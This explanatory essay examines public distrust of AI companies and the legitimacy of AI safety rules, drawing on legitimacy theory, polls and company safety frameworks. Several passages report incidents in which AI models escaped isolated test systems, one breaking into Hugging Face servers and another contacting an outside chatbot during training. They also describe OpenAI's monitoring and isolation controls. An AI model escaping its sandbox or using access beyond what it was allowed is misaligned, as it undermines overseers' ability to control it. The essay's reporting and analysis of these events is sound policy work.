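# Distrust of technology elites and the legitimacy of AI safety governance

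## What legitimacy means, and who makes AI safety rules

AI safety governance is the set of rules, standards, tests and institutions meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is law, but much of it is left to the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which decide for themselves which dangers to test for and how to respond to a bad result. The most serious of these dangers are called catastrophic risks, or very large-scale harms from AI, including loss of human control and human extinction.

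The people who know AI best mostly work for AI companies or have close ties to them. In the Western countries where pollsters have asked, most people want AI regulated but distrust those companies. People disagree about what should follow from this distrust. Some would still let the companies lead because they have the knowledge, while others see company-made safety rules as self-interested. Of those who want to take the decision away from companies, some look to legislatures and binding law, and some want ordinary citizens to have a direct say. The argument is hard to follow without distinguishing trust from legitimacy, two words that people often use interchangeably.

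### Trust and the right to decide

Trust is an attitude towards how someone will behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who trusts someone accepts being vulnerable to them and relies on them to be both competent and willing to do a particular thing. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", so a person may trust an AI company to keep its chatbot running but not to report a failed safety test. A person may also trust a company's competence but not its willingness. They may think its engineers are the best in the world and still doubt that it would hold back a profitable model, and hiring more engineers would not remove that doubt.

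In *Trust in justice*, a review of research on police and courts, Bradford, Jackson and Hough (2016) describe legitimacy as the belief that an institution has a right to its power and "is entitled to be obeyed". Trust, by contrast, they describe as positive expectations about an authority's intentions and abilities.

A software developer might think that Anthropic's executives care mainly about revenue, but still accept the company's ban on using its model to design weapons, because a seller may set terms of use for its own product. A nurse might think the same executives are capable and sincere, and expect them to test their models honestly, but deny that they have the right to decide how much risk of catastrophe everyone else must live with. Trusting a company is therefore different from accepting its right to make a decision. The developer and the nurse judge that right differently largely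 because the ban binds customers who chose the product, while a decision about catastrophic risk affects people who never agreed to the company's terms.

Bradford and colleagues argue that the legitimacy of the police comes largely from trust, because people grant an institution the right to its power when they judge that it uses that power properly. This applies only partly to AI companies, because good conduct confirms an authority that the police already hold by law, and AI companies hold no such authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) goes further, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask what right somebody had to choose its objectives. The main evidence is social media. Platforms made it far easier to publish and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should decide who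 gets seen. This evidence is only suggestive, since many critics would say that the platforms also performed badly.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that even those who dislike the rule should accept it. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority has that right, by some moral or democratic standard. A persuasive company could win acceptance for a power it should not have, and a properly elected parliament can pass a law that half the country considers illegitimate. Opinion polls measure only perceived legitimacy, so they cannot show whether an authority has the right to make a rule.

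Philosophers disagree about which standard of legitimacy to apply, and the choice matters a good deal for AI companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the consent standard to John Locke and the democratic justification of laws to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. For Joseph Raz, an authority is justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A company with unmatched knowledge of its own models might meet Raz's test, because its safety rules might protect people better than their own guesses would, but it would have very little claim to legitimacy under Locke's or Rousseau's standard until somebody authorised it.

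Legitimacy also does not require being right. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, a citizen can think a safety law is mistaken and still believe the legislature had the right to pass it.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input, meaning participation by the people, and output, meaning results that work for the people. His scheme became a standard way to assess the European Union. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput, the quality of the process between them. She judges it by how effective, accountable and transparent the process is, and by how far it includes and consults people outside government.

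A company might publish a policy for testing dangerous models. Before each release, its staff check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the score exceeds a threshold, the company delays the release until it has added safeguards.

Input legitimacy depends on who had a say in the threshold. If the safety team proposed it and the chief executive signed it, the people who would suffer in a pandemic had no say. The company could hold a public consultation, or adopt a threshold set by an elected legislature.

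Throughput legitimacy concerns how the process ran and whether outsiders could tell. It matters whether someone outside the product team marked the test, whether the chief executive can waive the threshold when a competitor is about to release, and whether the company then faces any consequences. Transparency has a limit here, because publishing a full set of test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one.

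Output is whether the policy worked, meaning it kept dangerous help from people who wanted it without blocking useful medical research.

Participation and good results can each make up for a shortage of the other. Schmidt argues that good procedure cannot make up for a shortage of either, but that corrupt or biased procedure discredits both. Similarly, research on the police has found that unfair treatment by an officer lowers people's trust a great deal, while fair treatment raises it only a little.

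Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add that process is indispensable where results stay unclear in the short term. Tests meant to prevent catastrophe are an extreme case. If no pandemic follows, nobody can tell whether the policy prevented one or whether none was coming. Scharpf thought the European Union had to rest its legitimacy on results because it lacked a directly elected government. An AI company has no voters either, and it cannot show anyone the results that matter most. It is therefore likely to rely on procedure, which by Schmidt's reasoning is not enough on its own.

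Meta, the owner of Facebook, has already tried something like this with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. Abiri grants that such bodies make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can justify only how a company applies its rules, not why it should hold that power at all.

Researchers have begun to apply these standards to AI. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees it. According to the paper, openness to community contributions may raise input legitimacy, while a cap on top-tier members and restricted seats on the governing board may lower it.

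*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for normative legitimacy that runs from "strong" to "failing". The lowest grade goes to arrangements in which private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Whether the imaginary testing policy deserves that grade depends on whether the company's authority counts as governmental. The policy can accurately be described either as a manufacturer testing its own product or as a company deciding, much as a state would, how much pandemic risk the world will run. Much of the disagreement over company-made safety rules is about which description to use.

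### Technology elites, and what it means to distrust them

The term "technology elites" covers the founders, executives, investors and senior researchers of the leading AI companies, together with the funders and experts who have close ties to them. Examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The term excludes a university computer scientist who has no company job or funding. The boundary is blurred because researchers move between companies, government institutes and the non-profit groups that test models. Members of the public may also see one group where insiders see rivals.

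Distrust of technology elites is different from dislike of what they make. Someone could use a chatbot every day and still think its makers dishonest. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. Trust in institutions mattered too, but the kind of trust that mattered varied by country, and they warn against treating trust in technology companies, regulators and scientific experts as interchangeable. They also point to earlier research in which distrust of human beings sometimes raised trust in AI. For instance, a person who thinks human moderators are biased may prefer a machine. The survey can't show which attitudes cause the others, but the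 correlations are enough to rule out reading a low opinion of AI as a low opinion of AI executives.

People with populist attitudes see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. Researchers measure these attitudes by asking whether people agree, for example, that the people and not politicians should make the most important decisions. Most researchers treat populism as a combination of hostility to elites and faith in the people and their right to rule, and many scales add a belief that politics pits good against evil. Hostility to elites alone therefore does not make someone a populist. For example, a person who distrusts AI executives may want a regulator staffed by civil servants with doctorates to police them, which would put a different elite in charge.

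In the jasmi.news essay *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun uses "AI populism" for a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold this view object to AI because of who is behind it. Their view combines distrust of elites with opposition to the technology, two attitudes that can exist separately.

### Who controls a safety measure

Safety measures differ in who can write them, change them and punish a breach. Five kinds cover most of the field.

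- A company writes, interprets and can rewrite its own internal policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as the company's models become more capable.
- Companies make voluntary commitments in public, and no court enforces them: at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks.
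- Companies propose or back some laws, as Anthropic did when it endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 act that makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- In third-party evaluation an outside organisation tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, as the non-profit METR does for OpenAI and Anthropic with access that the companies grant.
- A public body enforces binding law, as the European Commission does under the European Union's AI Act, which provides for fines on the makers of general-purpose models.

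An industry-led measure is one that AI companies design, propose, fund or enforce themselves. Internal policies and voluntary commitments qualify. SB 53 is a mixed case. It is binding law enforced by California's attorney general, and any influence companies had over it came earlier, while legislators were settling the text. Critics of such laws worry about regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the industry or its largest firms. Outside evaluation is also mixed, because a company that invites an evaluator can stop inviting it. If a statute gave the evaluator a right of access, the same people could run the same test with much more independence.

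What a safety measure requires is therefore separate from who controls it. The same test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons could appear, word for word, in a company's policy, a joint pledge or an act of parliament. People who object to the test itself will object to all three versions, but those whose objection is to who controls it may reject the company's version and welcome the parliament's.

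### What perceived legitimacy changes in practice

Researchers have studied compliance more than any other effect of legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a guide to research on public health law, report that people who regard an authority as legitimate tend to follow its rules even when nobody is watching, and that fair procedures strengthen this sense of obligation. Threats of punishment work only while somebody is watching. They can also displace people's own reasons for complying, which makes more surveillance necessary. Levi, Sachs and Tyler model legitimacy as a sense of obligation that then leads to compliance, so a survey that measures only the sense of obligation does not show whether people comply.

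Unlike rules on mask-wearing or speeding, AI safety rules place their main duties on a few large companies, which an inspector can watch. Tyler and Mentovich themselves suggest that, in public health, threats of punishment probably work better on producers than on individual consumers. Public belief in a rule therefore probably has little effect on whether OpenAI files a required report on time. It should matter more when a rule applies to many people. Thousands of developers build products on other companies' models, and anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters are public) and try to remove its safeguards. Inside the companies, an employee who notices a skipped test has to decide whether the rule is worth the trouble of reporting the violation.

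Legitimacy also affects how long a measure lasts. Max Weber, the sociologist whose ideas underlie most modern work on legitimacy, held that people behave more consistently when they believe in a social order than when they follow it from self-interest or habit. Abiri applies this to AI and predicts resistance, regulatory backlash and paralysis where systems perform well but people don't recognise them as legitimate. A company can keep its own policy for as long as it wants, but a statute needs a majority willing to keep it. If voters come to see a safety law as a favour to the companies that backed it, the next government can repeal it more easily, however sound the tests it requires.

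Tyler and Mentovich observe that a law's legitimacy becomes more contested when the law restricts beneficial conduct that people do not think is wrong. Rules that slow AI development fit this description. They could delay new medicines and make services more expensive, which people can picture, in exchange for a lower chance of a disaster that nobody has seen.

The case for smoking restrictions became more compelling once people recognised that smoke harmed bystanders as well as smokers. Advocates of an AI slowdown can make a similar argument, since the danger would fall on people who never chose to take the risk. But the public has to rely largely on experts to judge the danger, and many of those experts belong to the technology elites or are close to them. In public health, according to Tyler and Mentovich, people who mistrust the authorities' motives can become suspicious even of advice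 that would do them good. If the same happens with AI, people could discount a correct warning because of who gives it.

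## How much the public distrusts AI companies, governments and experts

Most Americans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, or in the government to regulate it effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. When asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none", and 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". For the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figures were 67% and 5%.

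Pew asked about two different jobs, building AI and regulating it, so its results don't show that Americans would rather leave AI to the companies. A person can expect Google to build its products fairly responsibly and Congress to regulate them badly, without wanting Google to regulate itself.

When pollsters ask about companies and the government on the same issue, people distrust the companies more. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, run in October, that covered data centres, the large computer facilities that train and run AI models. Seventy-one per cent did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is in society's best interest when developing data centres, while 59% distrusted the national government.

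In June 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. According to its article *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. Some of the change may come from people making up their minds, since about 7% chose neither in 2019 and almost everyone chose one in 2026. "Big Tech" also covers search engines, social networks and online shops, so the answers include grievances that have little to do with AI.

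### Companies and the people who run them

Americans seem to trust the leaders of AI companies even less than the companies themselves. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much" and 3% said they had a lot. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), published by Pew in December, also finds that few Americans are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests.

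Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%. Sixty-nine per cent distrusted Sam Altman, 70% Elon Musk, 71% Mark Zuckerberg and 81% Alex Karp, the most distrusted of the nine. Karp's company, Palantir, sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces and is not one of the main developers of advanced AI models, so his score probably reflects its government contracts and his politics more than any view about AI safety.

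### How the question changes the answer

Many polls ask about trust without specifying what someone is trusted to do. One example is YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November about the heads of major AI companies. Different respondents may have jobs, electricity bills or human extinction in mind when they answer.

The choice of answers matters too. The table gives the share of people who chose the most negative answer in three polls from 2026.

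| Poll | Trust in whom, and to do what | Most negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 21% ("none") |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | US government, to regulate AI effectively | 26% ("none") |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Leaders of AI companies, no task named | 45% ("none at all") |
| Millman, October | Big technology companies, to serve society's interest on data centres | 71% (no trust "at all") |

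A campaigner could therefore cite one real poll to say that a fifth of Americans have no trust in technology companies, or another to say that seven in ten have none. Pew offered five levels of confidence and a "not sure" option, so sceptics could express milder doubt, and 38% of its sample answered "not too much". Some of the gap may also be a real change of opinion, because the polls ran up to eight months apart. To separate the effect of wording from a change of opinion, a pollster would have to give different wordings to random halves of one sample.

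The data centre figure needs particularly careful interpretation because many people dislike having these buildings nearby. In an earlier poll with the same title, conducted in March, Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults and found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Some answers to USC's question may therefore reflect concern about electricity bills rather than doubt that OpenAI would report a failed safety test.

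In the same March poll, 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The first result concerns the honesty of businesses, but the second concerns the reliability of a product. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact could say they rarely trust AI-generated information without thinking that anyone had lied.

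Offering a middle answer can also change the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI. When Pew offered a middle answer along the lines of "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones. The same seems to hold for trust. Wording greatly affects how many people express distrust, but in every American poll above, more people distrust the companies or their leaders than trust them.

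### Party, age and use of AI

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose only from 62% to 67%, because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats partly offset each other. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

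Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. Republicans had already become the more trusting party by March 2025, two months after he took office, when Pew asked about trust in the US to regulate AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans had at least some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats. The speed of the change suggests that many people were judging the president more than any particular AI policy. If so, a Democratic president would probably win back many Democrats and lose many Republicans, and half the country could doubt an AI regulator that answers to the president at any given time.

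Opinion of the companies has divided along party lines too, though less sharply. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. John Gerzema, chief executive of the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that Big Tech had been on the left in his firm's poll for a decade, but that the AI companies in the poll, except Anthropic, had now "all shifted to the right".

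Republicans' trust is still low in absolute terms. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on an annual survey with Bentley University, found that only 35% of Republicans had "a lot" or "some" trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41% in 2025. They were still the most trusting political group. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is a weaker guide to opinion of the AI companies.

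Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It found that 68% said too little and 8% said too much. An October poll by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

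| Group | Millman: government doing too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | Navigator Research: want more regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76% | 68% | 66% |
| Democrats | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Independents | 72% | 61% | 56% |
| Republicans | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Heaviest AI users | 73% | 63% | 62% |
| Non-users | 76% | 71% | not given |

People who use AI heavily are only slightly less likely to favor regulation than everyone else. In USC's survey, support for more regulation was highest, at 84%, among people who used AI less than once a month, and lower among those who never used it. Most daily users in that survey also distrusted big technology companies. These findings give little support to the idea that people fear AI companies because they don't know the products, although the surveys don't show whether using AI makes people more relaxed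 about it or relaxed people use it more.

Views on whether the government has done enough depend more on people's expectations of AI than on their use of it. In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

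At least some young adults distrust the AI industry but are fairly relaxed about its products. Gallup found that among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Yet young people use AI more than older people and are more willing to rely on its judgement. In YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*, 22% of adults under 30 trusted AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of all adults.

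Young adults do not stand out much on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. Adults aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say so, at 64%.

### Whether distrust has grown

Distrust of AI executives was already widespread in 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Pew's lower figure of 59% does not show that distrust has fallen, because the Institute asked whether executives should be trusted to regulate, and many people who think a company builds its products carefully would still not trust its executives to do that.

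Only surveys that repeat a question can show a trend, and their results disagree. Pew's figure for companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026. In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Fox's surveys show a large shift against Big Tech, but over seven years and with a question that makes people choose whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat.

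Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. In a May CBS News survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately.

Demand for regulation has risen a little. Navigator's figure rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Annenberg's rose from 65% to 68% between spring and summer, a change small enough to be due to chance. Many more people now treat AI as urgent. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026, that share had risen to 21%, about the same as for crime or taxes, though still well below the 61% who chose inflation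 and the cost of living.

On this evidence, distrust of AI companies was already widespread when pollsters first asked about it, before 2026. Since then it has become more partisan and probably stronger among the young. Pew's February survey was too early to measure any effect of several company leaders' calls for a slowdown in the autumn.

### Outside the United States

Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five Britons had a negative view of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that Britons thought far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. The British figure can't be ranked against Pew's, because having a negative view of an industry is different from lacking confidence in it to do a particular job.

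The widest international comparison is a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The trust figures concern the technology, and a person in Lagos or Jakarta who trusts a chatbot may have no opinion of the American company behind it. Still, they suggest that American or British distrust may not be typical of the world.

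### Whom people would trust instead

Navigator asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry got 48%. A third of people picked a new federal AI agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines for sale in the US. AI companies got 21%, as did an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

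Independent experts were clearly the most popular choice in Navigator's question, but more than half of respondents left them out even though each person could pick three options. Picking from a list also shows only which options people prefer, and someone could choose experts as the least bad option. The word "independent" helps too, because it removes the suspicion people have of company scientists. The question named no real person or institution, and Americans might be less favorable towards an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models, or a professor whose laboratory has a grant from Google.

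A July survey that didn't list independent experts as an option found much less trust. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, which lobbies for smaller technology companies and wants checks on large ones. Fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. Nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included small businesses, state and local elected officials, Congress and the Trump administration. The equivalent share in Navigator's poll was 17%. Navigator's list included experts and a new agency, which probably explains a good part of the difference, though the instruction to pick three must also have encouraged people to name somebody.

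Elections do not offer an easy solution either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it.

Yet the same poll found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Similarly, in Annenberg's survey in February and March, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should and 33% were unsure. In a Pew survey conducted in the same weeks, two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well.

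Many Americans evidently want the government to do a job they expect it to do badly. Pew asked about competence rather than the right to decide, so the answers show that most of the country would expect a public regulator to fail from the start, but they don't show that people would reject it as illegitimate.

AI companies know the most about their own models, but most people doubt that they would use that knowledge in the public's interest. Independent experts come closest to being widely trusted, but they have no power to make rules. Someone would also have to appoint them, pay them and get them access to the models, and the obvious candidates are the government and the companies.

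## The case for letting AI companies lead on safety

People who want AI companies to lead on safety argue that nobody else can do the work well enough or soon enough. Companies see new models long before outsiders do, and some models are never released. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI models escaped their isolated system and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A regulator that inspected only products on sale would not have examined that model.

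Companies can also change their rules quickly. OpenAI began treating the July events as a security incident on 5 July. By 18 August it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also rewriting its safety framework and had introduced monitoring that used about 20% more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it came into force in August 2024.

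Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and its rivals come under pressure to match it. In an October reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the responsible company is "at the frontier".

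Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread this way. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. It also credits these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules. Legislators could require companies to publish safety frameworks partly because several companies had already shown that it was practical. However, the spread of these policies doesn't show that they make anyone safer.

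This is mostly an argument from output legitimacy, namely that people should accept the companies' lead because doing so will make them safer. Few defenders want companies to be free of outside pressure. Amodei wrote in the same reply that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society", and he has called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.

### How a company safety framework works

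Company safety frameworks set rules under which, if a model becomes capable of helping with a certain harm, the company must add certain safeguards before it goes further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a current example. OpenAI wrote it to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and uses it alongside an older framework of its own.

OpenAI begins by naming the harms it will look for:

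- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control over a model.

It mainly concerns severe cases, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses.

It then sets capability thresholds that divide each danger into tiers. For biological weapons, a tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine. A tier 2 model could enable a novice with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.

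Before a release, staff run tests and compare the scores with levels they set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier, but a high score shows only that it may have, because the tests measure the danger only indirectly. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about viruses might still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore looks for further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because staff could not rule it out.

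A more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. OpenAI then assesses the remaining risk. If it is too high, OpenAI withholds the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. If it is acceptable, staff record why they think so and what could make their reasoning fail.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company insiders decide on safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends them, top executives approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outside experts may give advice but have no vote. Insiders also control changes to the framework. Executives and safety staff can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

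On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the precautions the company takes from the start of training. A model passes through three stages, and OpenAI relies on different protections at each.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
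| Release | Customers' own tasks | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and later investigation of misuse |

Before an OpenAI model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also wants to support its decisions with safety cases, which are already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". In a safety case for a training run, OpenAI might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, then describe the barriers, the results of attempts to break through them, and the alarm that would go off if one failed. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model. In September it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability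 makes AI behave in ways that are hard to predict.

An incident on 20 September tested these precautions. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No legislature could have reacted so fast, but this was the second time in three months that an OpenAI model had got past its isolation, and the company had promised better security after the first.

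### How defenders answer the conflict of interest

The executives who can reject a safety recommendation are also responsible for revenue. Those who favor letting companies lead on safety accept that this is a conflict of interest, but argue that publication, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and support for some laws limit it.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. The August *Risk Report* (2026) included some unflattering facts about the company. As The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

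The disclosure supports the claim that publication can expose a company's failures. It also shows how long a failure can last under self-regulation. In February 2026, while these filters were still off, Anthropic publicly cited its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as one of the successes of its policy.

Outside evaluators can check claims that readers cannot. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes (*METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Anthropic has also given the power to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

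Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. Anthropic's policy prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches of its safety rules. In 2026 the company added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

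Some Anthropic staff speak bluntly in public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", the Anthropic safety executive Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities. His remarks suggest staff can discuss the general danger openly. Reporting a colleague for breaking a rule is harder, and the public has little way to know how often anyone does it.

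Support for legislation is the strongest of the four answers, because a law can still bind a company that changes its mind. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers like itself. A careful company has good reason to want such rules, since they make its competitors pay for safety too. Critics reply that companies support the rules that suit them, but a law can be useful even if a company backs it out of self-interest.

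### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Letting companies lead on safety has also been US government policy for much of the period since 2023. In July of that year, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release, with some help from outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their most valuable models from theft. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation covering the same issues took effect.

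President Biden followed the companies' voluntary commitments with an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Companies made further promises at international summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, as part of its progress on the summit promises. The voluntary system therefore led companies to write down rules that outsiders could hold them to.

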